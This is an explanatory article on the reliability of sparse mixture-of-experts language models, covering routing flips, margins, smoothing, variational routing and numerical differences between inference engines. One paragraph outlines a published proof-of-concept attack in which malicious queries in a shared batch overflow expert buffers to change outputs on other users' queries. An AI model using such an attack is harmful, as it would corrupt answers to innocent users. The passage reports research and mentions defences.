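# Reliability of sparse mixture-of-experts language models

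## How a sparse mixture-of-experts model works and how it can fail

A sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks called experts. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), a small learned function called the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores run. A dense model has no router and uses all its parameters, the learned numbers inside the network, on every token.

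Sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) models appeal to developers because they can store far more parameters than they use for each token, which reduces computation. But they depend on yes-or-no choices about which experts to use, made for every token at every MoE layer, and each choice can go wrong in ways that have no counterpart in a dense model.

### One token through the layer

A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward part with a set of experts, each usually an ordinary feed-forward network.

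Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, give the calculation for Mixtral 8x7B, a model with 32 layers and eight experts in each. When a token's vector $x$ arrives at a layer, the router multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$ and gets one score per expert:

$$s = xW$$

Top-k routing then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and discards the rest. In Mixtral $k$ is 2. Call the chosen set $S$. The layer turns the chosen scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one:

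$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

Finally it runs the chosen experts $E_i$ and adds up their outputs in those proportions:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

The block adds $y$ to the token's running vector and passes the result to the next block, where a different router scores a different set of experts.

Suppose the three highest expert scores for a token are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9. The top two experts run, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The third does not run, although its score is only 0.1 below the second. The routing margin is this gap between the last expert chosen and the first one left out. If a disturbance raised the third score from 0.9 to 1.05, the third expert would replace the second and get a weight of about 0.28. A change in the set of chosen experts is called a routing flip.

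*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the softmax to all the experts first and then sets the unchosen weights to zero, so the remaining weights add up to less than one. If eight experts have equal scores and two run, each of the two gets a weight of 1/8 under the DeepSeekMoE rule and 1/2 under Mixtral's. Renormalising over the chosen experts therefore hides near-ties, because their weights add up to one however narrowly they were chosen. The later DeepSeek-V3 model does renormalise, after scoring each expert separately with a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

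Despite their name, Mixtral's experts mostly don't specialize in subjects such as law or biology. Jiang and colleagues counted which experts the router chose for different kinds of text and found very similar distributions for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The patterns they did find were closer to syntax. For example, the router always sent indentation in computer code to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

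Shared experts run on every token, whatever the router's scores. Dai and colleagues added them to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so that the routed experts could specialise. Load balancing pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts during training, using an extra penalty or a small correction to each expert's score. Without it, the router can send almost all tokens to a few experts, a failure called expert collapse. Expert parallelism spreads the experts over many chips, so each token's vector travels to the chips that hold its chosen experts and the outputs travel back. The DeepSeek-V3 developers split the experts 64 ways during training.

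### Active and total parameters

An MoE model's size can be given as total parameters, which are all the parameters it stores, or active parameters, which are the ones it uses to process a single token. Mixtral has about 47 billion (47B) total parameters and 13B active ones. Readers can check both counts using the layer sizes that Jiang and colleagues publish.

Each Mixtral expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or 176.2 million parameters, a figure that also appears in *ResMoE* (2025), a paper on compressing such models. Eight experts in each of 32 layers come to 45.1 billion parameters. Attention adds about 1.3 billion, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back add about 0.3 billion, for a total of 46.7 billion. Only two experts per layer run on any one token, so the model uses 11.3 billion expert parameters and 12.9 billion parameters overall for each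 token. The routers, which choose the experts, are matrices of 4,096 by 8. All 32 together hold about a million parameters, roughly one in 45,000 of the model's total.

Developers have since built much sparser models. Alibaba's flagship in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) runs 8 of 128 experts per token and has no shared experts. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) runs 4 of 128. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with the same 13B active parameters as Mixtral and more than eight times the total. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the shared experts of its predecessors. The Kimi team (2026) at the Chinese lab Moonshot used 16 of 896 experts and called routing at that sparsity a "first-order" challenge. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one of the newest models, from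 November, which has 375B total parameters and 23B active.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2024 | 47B | 13B | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235B | 22B | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 116.8B | 5.1B | 4% |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400B | 13B | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600B | 49B | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2,800B | 104B | 4% |
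| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 2026 | 375B | 23B | 6% |

The share of parameters that are active differs from the share of experts that run, because attention and any shared experts process every token. Kimi K3 runs under 2% of its routed experts but uses nearly 4% of its parameters. The glossary in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) distinguishes the two ratios for this reason. According to the same glossary, the experts' computation grows with the number of experts that run, while the size of the saved model grows with the total number of experts.

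The number of active parameters also depends on how they are counted. OpenAI includes the table that converts vectors back to tokens but leaves out the one that converts tokens to vectors. For the 32B-parameter model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), this choice alone changes the active count from 3.31B to 3.75B, a difference of 13%. Even when counted the same way, models with equal active parameters do not necessarily require equal computation, as the appendix to *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) notes for its pairs of dense and sparse models.

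### Four kinds of failure

**The router changes its choice.** A rounding difference, a typo or noise inside the network shifts the router's scores slightly, and if the routing margin is small, the token goes to different experts. The layer's output then jumps by the difference between the old experts' contribution and the new experts' contribution, whereas a smooth function would change only slightly. The switch may be harmless, since different experts can produce similar outputs for the same token. It does damage when the new experts handle the token worse than the old ones, which is one form of misrouting.

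A dense model cannot suffer a routing flip. It is not immune to small disturbances, though. Every language model, dense or sparse, finally has to settle on one next token, and when two candidates are almost equally likely a tiny numerical difference can tip the result. What the MoE design adds is many more places for a near-tie, all of them upstream of that last step. (Designers can remove some of them. In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 picks experts by a fixed rule applied to the token's identity, so rounding errors have nothing to act on there. A typo that produces a different token still changes the choice.)

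**The chosen expert is weak.** The router works undisturbed but sends the token to an expert that hasn't learned enough to handle it. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so one that receives too few early in training stays weak. Dai and colleagues give this as a reason to balance the load across experts. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, some experts stopped being used at all in early training runs for Trinity Large, and the model stopped improving until the team changed its balancing method.

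In a dense model, every token trains every parameter, so the tokens can't all go to one part and leave another undertrained. A dense model can still be weak on a subject it rarely saw in training.

**An expert is missing.** Under expert parallelism, when a chip fails, the experts on it become unavailable. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system for recovering from such failures. One of its responses is to block the lost experts' scores so that each token goes to the highest-scoring experts still running.

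Large dense models can lose weights too, since they are also spread over several chips. The first few layers of DeepSeek-V3 are dense, so Li and colleagues split each of those layers over four chips and keep several copies. When one chip fails, its whole group of four becomes unusable and the tokens go to a healthy copy. An MoE layer can also keep running with fewer experts, though its answers may be somewhat worse, or much worse, depending on which experts it lost.

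**The input differs from the training data.** This is distribution shift, and it affects every kind of language model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MoE-RBench*, list performance drops under perturbation and distribution shift among the known problems of dense models before asking whether sparse ones do better. An MoE model has an additional weakness because its router learned from the same data as its experts. On unfamiliar text, the experts may perform poorly and the router may also pick the wrong ones. However, if different experts learned different domains, at least one might suit the new data. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, cite earlier work that takes this view. Mixtral gives it little support because its routing shows little dependence on topic, but Mixtral has only eight large experts per layer, and models with hundreds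 of small ones may divide the work differently.

These failures can cause one another. Text in a rare language might produce small routing margins, which make flips likely, and the flips might send tokens to experts trained on few such tokens. Measuring only the final accuracy does not show which of these steps caused the errors.

### More robust than which dense model?

Whether MoE models are more or less robust than dense ones depends on which dense model they are compared with, and there are three sensible ways to choose it.

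One way to compare a sparse model with a dense one is to match active parameters, so that both do about the same work per token. Mixtral would then be compared with a dense model of 13 billion parameters. This is the natural choice for anyone paying to run the model. Chen and colleagues mostly did this, for instance comparing a sparse model that has 350 million active parameters to a dense one of 410 million. But the sparse model stores several times more parameters, so if it is more reliable, the extra capacity may be the whole explanation.

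Matching total parameters removes that advantage, but Mixtral would then be compared with a dense 47B model that does more than three times as much work on each token. Dai and colleagues regard the dense model of equal total size as the upper bound on what an MoE model can achieve. Sun and colleagues make the same comparison but conclude that the MoE model can beat the dense model on noisy inputs, because in their theory sparse activation filters out noise. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the upper bound concerns ordinary performance. However, the theory assumes a router that always picks correctly, which rules out flips and misrouting, so it cannot show that the benefit of sparsity under noise survives a fallible router.

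The remaining option is to train both models on the same data. DeepSeekMoE 16B and the dense DeepSeek 7B were trained on the same corpus of two trillion tokens and perform comparably, with the sparse model using about 40% of the computation. Because they share a corpus, neither model had seen more of the test material than the other, which matters a great deal for distribution shift. However, the two models differ in both active and total parameters. The same data may also affect the two designs differently, since MoE models overfit more to repeated data, according to the subtitle of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026). Chen and colleagues matched some of their pairs on data and one of the two sizes, but it is not possible to match a pair on everything.

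The choice can reverse a verdict even without any stress. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, Jiang and colleagues measured 84.4% for Mixtral. The dense Llama 2 13B, which matches it on active parameters, scored 80.7%, and Llama 2 70B, about half as large again as Mixtral in total, scored 85.4%. Mixtral is the better model in one comparison and the worse one in the other. (These models also learned from different data, so the third kind of match fails in both.)

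A second ambiguity is what to measure. Accuracy under stress is a model's score on the noisy or unfamiliar test, and the drop is how far that score falls below the model's own score on the clean test. Suppose a sparse model falls from 80% to 70% and a dense one from 70% to 64%. The sparse model is more accurate under stress, but it also lost more, ten points against six. Someone choosing a model to deploy should probably care about accuracy under stress. The drop is needed to judge whether routing makes a network fragile, though it misleads if one model's clean score was so low that it had little room to fall.

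This problem is worst when the models are matched on active parameters, because the sparse model's extra capacity tends to raise its accuracy on the standard test, and that advantage carries over to its accuracy under stress. A paper can then truthfully report that the MoE model was more accurate on every stress test, even though its accuracy also fell further on each one. Chen and colleagues report accuracy on the standard and hard tests separately, so readers can work out both the accuracy under stress and the size of the drop.

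## Why a tiny change can switch experts

The feed-forward network in a dense model is a continuous function of its input. A small change to a token's vector may have a larger effect on the output, but the effect shrinks as the change shrinks. An MoE layer behaves the same way as long as the router selects the same experts. The output jumps where two experts tie for the last place in the selection. If a token is close enough to the tie, even a tiny change can cause this jump, and the size of the jump does not depend on the size of the change.

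### A worked example

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them on each token. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert here outputs a single number (a real one outputs a vector of thousands of numbers). A disturbance raises the score of expert C by 0.002 and changes nothing else.

| Expert | Output | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
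| A | 1 | 2.000 | 0.731 | 2.000 | 0.731 |
| B | 4 | 1.001 | 0.269 | 1.001 | 0 |
| C | −2 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.002 | 0.269 |
| D | 0 | −1.000 | 0 | −1.000 | 0 |

Before the disturbance, the layer's output is 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 4, or about 1.81. Afterwards it is 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × (−2), or about 0.19. If the layer ran all four experts, with softmax weights over all four scores, the same disturbance would change the output only from 0.973 to 0.972.

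At the exact tie, B and C have equal scores, so the softmax gives either of them the same weight $g$, and A's weight doesn't depend on which of the two runs. The only thing that changes is the output that $g$ multiplies:

$$\text{jump} = g\,\big(E_C(x) - E_B(x)\big)$$

In this example, the jump is 0.269 × (−2 − 4), or about −1.61. The jump therefore grows with the weight given to the swapped expert and with the difference between the two experts' outputs. If A's score were 5 instead of 2, that weight would be only 0.018, and the swap would move the output by about 0.11. If A's score were still 2 but C's output were 3.9 instead of −2, the swap would move the output by about 0.03.

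The expert in last place has the smallest weight of the $k$ chosen, so if the weights add up to one, its weight can't exceed $1/k$. That limit is a half in Mixtral and one sixteenth in a model that runs 16 experts per token. Running more experts makes each jump smaller, other things being equal, but it doesn't make ties any rarer.

### How much disturbance the margin can absorb

Write $\gamma$ for the routing margin, the gap in scores at the cut-off. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that the set of chosen experts stays the same whenever the disturbance changes every score by less than half the margin:

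$$\max_i |\Delta s_i| < \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

If each expert's score changes by less than half the gap between the weakest chosen expert and the strongest rejected one, those two scores can't meet, so the router's choice stays the same. In the example the gap is 0.001, so the guarantee covers changes below 0.0005. The disturbance was 0.002, so the guarantee didn't apply.

The factor of one half is the best possible, since lowering B by 0.0006 and raising C by 0.0006 would swap them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adding the same amount to all four scores changes nothing, and D's score could rise by 1.9 without affecting the choice.

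Each score is a dot product between the token's vector and one row of the router's matrix, so a disturbance can change a score by at most the disturbance's length times the row's length. Labzin and colleagues use this to turn the condition into a limit on the disturbance, so the choice is safe if the disturbance, counting only the part of the vector that the router reads, is shorter than $\gamma$ divided by twice the length of the longest row. A margin of 0.1 may therefore be ample in one model and too small in another, because the limit depends on the scale of the router's weights.

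### How much of the input space lies near a tie

The margin describes one token, whereas Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study the whole space of possible inputs in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. They classify ties by order. In an order-1 tie, one chosen and one rejected expert share the score at the cut-off; in an order-2 tie, three experts share it, and so on. In three dimensions, order-1 ties form walls that divide the space into regions, each with its own fixed set of experts. Higher-order ties occur at the edges and corners where walls meet.

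The walls have no thickness, so an input chosen at random has zero probability of landing exactly on one. What matters is how many inputs lie close enough for a disturbance to push them across. Tran Huu and colleagues take a ball of radius $R$ in the input space and bound the fraction of it that lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an order-$n$ tie. To leading order the bound is

$$C_n \, N_n \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{R}\right)^n$$

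where $N_n$ is the number of groups of $n+1$ experts that could tie, and $C_n$ depends only on $n$ and the number of dimensions. Each extra order brings another factor of $\varepsilon/R$. For small disturbances, then, nearly all the space near a tie is near a wall, and the typical flip swaps one expert for one other.

The bound is much less useful for estimating how common near-ties are. Mixtral has 28 pairs of experts per layer and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which makes $C_1$ about 51 and the bound about 1,430 × $\varepsilon/R$. This limits the affected share of the space to 14% when the disturbance is one ten-thousandth of the radius, but the limit exceeds 100% when the disturbance is one thousandth. A layer with 128 experts has 8,128 pairs, so its bound is looser still. The calculation also assumes that inputs are spread evenly through the ball, but real token vectors cluster, and training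 might have put those clusters far from the walls or right beside them.

Tran Huu and colleagues also model a token's vector that drifts at random, as a particle does in Brownian motion. They prove that it reaches a tie sooner or later with probability one, and that the first tie it reaches is always a wall. To hit an edge, two score gaps would have to reach zero at the same instant, and a random walk in two or more dimensions never hits a point fixed in advance. The chance of having reached a tie by time $t$ is at least

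$$2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $r$ is the distance to the nearest wall, scaled by the strength of the noise in that direction. That comes to 32% at $t = r^2$, 62% at $4r^2$ and 92% at $100r^2$. A token twice as far from the wall takes about four times as long to get there.

Random drift is certain to reach a boundary between experts only if it continues forever. A rounding error or a typo moves a token only once, by a limited amount, and many tokens will have margins wide enough to keep the same experts. Tran Huu and colleagues add that adversarial or structured disturbances may not behave like random drift.

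### Smoothing the switch

Their proposed fix lets the runner-up start contributing before it reaches the cut-off. Take a rejected expert whose score $s_i$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the $k$-th highest score $s_{(k)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is now a width measured in scores. Its position in that band is

$$u = \frac{s_i - s_{(k)} + \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

which runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the cut-off. The layer runs this expert too, and multiplies its share, before the weights are scaled to add up to one, by $u / (u + (1-u)^{50})$. At the cut-off both competitors run with equal weight, so it no longer matters which of them is officially in the top $k$. With a band of width 0.1, the disturbance in the worked example would move the output from 1.001 to 0.999.

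The new function is continuous, but it can be steep. The multiplier climbs from 0 to 0.95 within the lowest tenth of the band. If C's score rose from 0.901 to 0.911 in the example, the output would fall from 1.81 to 1.09. Because smoothing spreads the jump over only a narrow range of scores, it protects against rounding errors more than against larger disturbances.

The model learns the band's width during training, through a penalty that targets an average of half an extra expert per token. With top-2 routing, that is a quarter more expert computation.

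Tran Huu and colleagues confirmed on a small image model with 32 experts that smoothing removes the jump without changing the weights. They then trained six-layer language models with 16 experts on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested them on clean text and on text with 2.5% of the words replaced by a meaningless token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better.

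| Routing | Clean text | Corrupted text | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary top-2 | 35.52 | 44.18 | 1.24 |
| Smoothed, 2.5 experts on average | 34.35 | 42.85 | 1.25 |
| Smoothed during training only | 34.62 | 43.18 | 1.25 |

The smoothed model is better on both clean and corrupted text, but corruption raises its perplexity by the same proportion as it did before smoothing. This isn't very surprising, because replacing a whole word changes the input a lot and tests near-ties only incidentally.

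In the last row, the training schedule phased the smoothing out, so the finished model has hard jumps again, but it keeps about three quarters of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from easier training. Some of the rest may come from the extra half expert. In a separate comparison, a smoothed model with 4.5 experts scored 33.30, against 33.88 for ordinary top-4 and 33.41 for top-5, though the gap to top-5 is about as large as the variation between training runs. ReLU routing, another continuous design, did slightly worse than smoothing (35.35 on clean text).

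### Noise and routing flips in Granite

In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) tested how often flips happen in a trained language model, IBM's Granite-MoE-3B, which has 32 MoE layers and runs 8 of 40 experts per token. The experiment first appeared in Li's master's thesis, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025).

Researchers fine-tuned a mixture-of-experts model on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science, then added random noise to the token vectors just before the attention part of a block. They compared the experts the router chose with and without the noise. They added noise to only one layer at a time so that errors from earlier layers couldn't build up.

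They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Identical sets score 1. When 8 experts run, swapping one gives a score of 7/9, or 0.78, swapping two gives 0.60, and swapping three gives 0.45. Li and Wicker later repeated the test on DeepSeekMoE 16B and Qwen1.5-MoE. Noise levels are fractions of the average length of a token's vector.

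| Noise level | Total noise in Granite, as a share of vector length | Granite | DeepSeekMoE 16B | Qwen1.5-MoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 4% | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.938 |
| 0.002 | 8% | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| 0.005 | 20% | 0.650 | 0.712 | 0.614 |
| 0.010 | 39% | 0.422 | 0.624 | 0.532 |

At the two lowest levels, Granite's router swapped roughly one expert for every three or four tokens. At 0.005 it swapped nearly two of the eight experts per token, and at 0.01 more than three. These are averages over the ten layers that Li and Wicker selected as the most sensitive, so an average over all of Granite's layers would be lower.

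Noise at the 0.005 level is about a fifth as long as the vector it disturbs, which is too large to call "minute", as Li and Wicker do. The noise level sets the spread of the noise in each coordinate, and Granite's vectors have 1,536 coordinates, so the total length of the noise is about 39 times the nominal level. The second column of the table shows this length. The first two rows best represent a small disturbance, and there the routers' choices mostly stayed the same.

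Counting from zero, the least stable layers were 0–1, 5–8, 19–20 and 28–31, and Li found the last group to be the worst. Li and Wicker suggest that the first layers are unstable because they handle raw token vectors, and the others because they sit at transition points in the network, but they did not test either explanation. Li warns that the pattern is specific to this model.

### Routing with a distribution of scores

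Li and Wicker's remedy, variational routing, is a Bayesian method that replaces the router's fixed scores with a probability distribution over plausible scores. A small network uses the token's vector to predict this distribution, a bell curve centred on the router's original scores plus a learned correction. A covariance matrix describes how far each score might vary and which scores tend to vary together. The layer draws 35 sets of scores from the distribution, applies the softmax to each, averages the results and runs the experts with the highest averages.

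Training balances the ordinary task loss against a penalty for score distributions that differ from a bell curve of standard width centered on the original scores. Without the penalty, the extra network could shrink the spread to zero, making the scores fixed again. Li and Wicker froze the rest of the model and applied the method only to the ten sensitive layers.

At the 0.005 noise level, the overlap rose from 0.650 to 0.886 in Granite. It rose much less in DeepSeekMoE (0.712 to 0.758) and Qwen1.5-MoE (0.614 to 0.672), perhaps because Li and Wicker tuned the method's settings only on Granite. Their headline figure of a 38% improvement in stability matches the Granite result in Li's thesis, where the overlap rose from 0.650 to 0.897.

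The method doesn't remove the jump, because it still ends with a top-k choice, and the averaged probabilities it chooses among can also tie. Because the averages come from random draws, a token near a tie might get different experts on two runs of the same input unless the software fixes the random seed.

Its clearest effect is on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On OpenBookQA, Granite's expected calibration error (the average gap between the two) fell from 0.252 to 0.015, while its accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 74.0%. The other two models also became much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy.

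On medical exam questions, calibration also improved, but Granite's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.4% and Qwen's from 54.2% to 49.0%, which conflicts with the claim that the method doesn't degrade accuracy. None of the baselines rescales the model's final output probabilities, a common fix for overconfidence that takes little compute, so it's unclear how much of the calibration gain requires changing the router.

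In Granite the extra networks add 1.15% to the parameters active on each token and 1.07% to the computation. This low overhead depends on having few experts. The covariance matrix takes 820 numbers per token per layer for 40 experts, but about 402,000 for the 896 experts of Kimi K3. A simpler variant predicts a single number per token, a temperature that controls how randomly the layer picks its experts. It adds only 0.67% to the computation, but Li found its training unstable, with the temperature tending to collapse towards zero.

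### When a flip does no harm

The overlap score counts all swaps equally, even one between two experts with nearly the same output. Granite runs eight experts per token, so a swap at the cut-off involves at most an eighth of the total weight. Li and Wicker's noise test recorded which experts ran but not whether the model's answers changed.

In another experiment in the thesis, Li replaced top-k routing with a random draw that favored experts with higher scores, at one Granite layer at a time. Accuracy fell sharply when this was done in either of the first two layers. In most middle and later layers it barely moved, and calibration often improved. Together with the noise test, this suggests that flips are frequent in both the first two layers and the last layers of Granite, but do harm mainly in the first two. However, multiple-choice accuracy is a coarse measure, and random routing at one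 layer shows little about the effect of flips at many layers at once.

Larger changes to the set of experts do make the model worse. In OLMoE, an open model that runs 8 of 64 experts, Labzin and colleagues replaced the router's input at selected layers with a prediction made from other layers. Their most detailed predictions recovered 70% of the original experts and increased the model's loss by 0.118, which raised perplexity by about 13%. The crudest predictions recovered 32% of the experts and raised perplexity by about 81%. These results don't show how much each switched expert adds to the loss, because the substitution also changed the weights the router gave to the experts that stayed.

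A direct test would record the outputs of both competing experts at each near-tie, along with the weight the router gives the selected one. Tran Huu and colleagues came closest to this, but they used a small image model and points they had picked because the jump there was large.

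## When the same model routes differently on different machines

Ordinary computer arithmetic can change routing even without the deliberate noise described in the last section. Two machines that run the same weights on the same text can calculate slightly different router scores and so choose different experts.

### Where the numerical differences come from

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 100 and 0.4, rounds to 100, adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

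Language models often run in formats about that coarse. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 (about 0.008) apart. If a router calculated its scores in BF16, the scores 1.001 and 1.000 from the worked example above would both round to 1 and tie.

The order of the additions depends on the kernel, the low-level routine that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on the chip. According to *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), software libraries choose kernels to suit the hardware, the number format and the batch size (the number of inputs the chip processes together). The kernels are mathematically equivalent but round differently.

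Batch size matters most to someone who sends the same question twice to the same service, because it varies with the number of other users. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab argues that this varying load is the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent answers. The company wrote kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, and with them the dense model Qwen3-8B gave the same output every time.

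In *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, Chugh reports an experiment from the same post. The company asked Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model, the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. It got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. Routing flips may have contributed, but the experiment didn't separate their effect from that of near-ties between next tokens, which also occur in dense models.

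### When an answer depends on other people's requests

Batch size changes only the rounding. Capacity limits can let the content of other requests change an answer much more directly. Under expert parallelism, every chip waits for the one with the busiest experts, so some software limits how many tokens an expert may take from a batch. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts package*, the documentation for part of the training library Megatron-Core, gives the formula:

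$$\text{capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens} \times k}{\text{experts}} \times \text{capacity factor}$$

With 4,096 tokens, top-2 routing and eight experts, each expert receives 1,024 tokens on average, and a capacity factor of 1.25 limits each to 1,280. Under token dropping, tokens above an expert's limit get no output from it at that layer.

The software also needs a rule for choosing which tokens to drop. NVIDIA's version keeps the tokens the router gave the highest probabilities. The model in *OpenMoE* (2024) kept whichever tokens came first. If the router tended to send line breaks to one expert and a text opened with many of them, they would fill that expert, and it would drop every later token routed to it.

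When several users' requests share a batch, one user's tokens can push another's out of an expert's buffer. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, used malicious queries to change a model's output on harmless queries in the same batch. They describe the attack as a proof of concept in a toy setting, and they found defences that block or weaken it. The attack works only if the attacker's queries are in the same batch as the victim's.

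Current training libraries mostly avoid the problem by not dropping tokens. *MegaBlocks* (2022) found that dropping tokens significantly lowered model quality, and cited earlier work in which some models needed a capacity factor of 11 to avoid it. In Megatron-Core, dropping is off by default. NVIDIA's *bridge.training.utils.moe_token_drop*, which documents an optional function that turns it on, warns that it "may affect convergence". According to *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Configuration*, the capacity limit in MaxText, a Google training library, works only with dense matrix multiplication, which is generally slower for these models.

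Limits on how many tokens each expert can process may return when models are served to users. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes such limits to reduce delays, and lets overflowing tokens try other experts on the same chip. In a service that adopted this method, each answer would again depend on the other requests in its batch.

Even when no tokens are dropped, the number of tokens an expert processes depends on what other users in the same batch wrote, and this may affect the rounding inside that expert. NVIDIA notes that an MoE layer without a capacity limit has to handle data whose shape changes from batch to batch.

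### Counting the flips between two engines

Ma and colleagues measured how often rounding changes which experts a model uses in practice. Many developers generate text with one program, or engine, and train the model with another. The researchers had Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, answer 2,048 maths problems using the SGLang engine. They then ran the same text, including about 20 million answer tokens, through the training engine Megatron with the same weights.

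The engines chose different sets of experts in about 10% of routing decisions. The sets differed in at least one layer for 94% of tokens, and in about six layers per token on average. If each layer had an independent 10% chance of a change, more than 99% of tokens would have changed somewhere, so the changes must cluster in some tokens. Clustering makes sense because a change in one layer alters the vector that all later routers receive.

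To see how much this changed the model's predictions, Ma and colleagues compared the probability that each engine gave to every answer token. Let $r_t$ be Megatron's probability for token $t$ divided by SGLang's. They estimated the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, as the average over all $N$ tokens:

$$D \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \left(r_t - 1 - \ln r_t\right)$$

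The result is zero if the engines agree exactly. It was about $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ for Qwen3-30B-A3B and $6.4 \times 10^{-4}$ for the dense Qwen3-8B. Those figures would correspond to errors of about 5.5% and 3.6% if every token were off by the same proportion, but a few tokens were off by much more. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense model.

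So almost every token took a different path through the network on the second engine, but most of the probabilities barely changed. This fits the earlier point that a flip at the cut-off often swaps two experts that have little weight or similar outputs.

The comparison with Qwen3-8B is loose because the two models differ in more than routing. A better test is to force Megatron to use the experts that SGLang chose. When Ma and colleagues did this, the divergence fell to $7.5 \times 10^{-4}$, which closed almost nine tenths of the gap to the dense model. They repeated the test on several MoE models:

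| Model | Divergence, free routing | Divergence, same experts | Tokens per million off by more than double, free routing | Same, same experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.00137 | 0.00070 | 254 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (fine-tuned) | 0.00406 | 0.00117 | 2,250 | 216 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (fine-tuned) | 0.00103 | 0.00050 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 0.00037 | 0.00019 | 17 | 0.7 |

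Routing flips add to the disagreement between engines. Holding the choice of experts fixed cut the divergence by about half or more in all four models. But even with free routing, the MoE model Moonlight has a lower divergence than the dense Qwen3-8B.

Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, which makes the rounding even coarser. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated text in FP8, an 8-bit format, and trained in BF16 as a stress test. They tracked the divergence between the engines but not how many experts changed, so their results don't show how much quantisation alone disturbs routing.

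### Why the mismatch can wreck reinforcement learning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this, scores each answer against the others for the same problem.

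Developers often update the weights several times on one batch of answers, so the later updates use answers generated by an older version of the model. The importance ratio corrects for this by weighting each token by the probability the current model gives it, divided by the probability the older one gave it. If the current model is twice as likely to generate a token, the token counts double. GRPO clips the ratio to a range around 1 (0.8 to 1.27 in Ma and colleagues' runs) to keep single tokens from dominating an update.

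Zheng and colleagues split the ratio into two factors. Write $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the older model's probability in the generating engine, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the same model's probability in the training engine, and $\pi$ for the current model's probability in the training engine:

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

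The factor $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$ measures the mismatch between the engines, and $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ measures how stale the answers are. Routing flips affect both, because rounding can change which experts are selected even when the weights stay the same, and each weight update can change the selection again. Researchers call the combined effect router drift.

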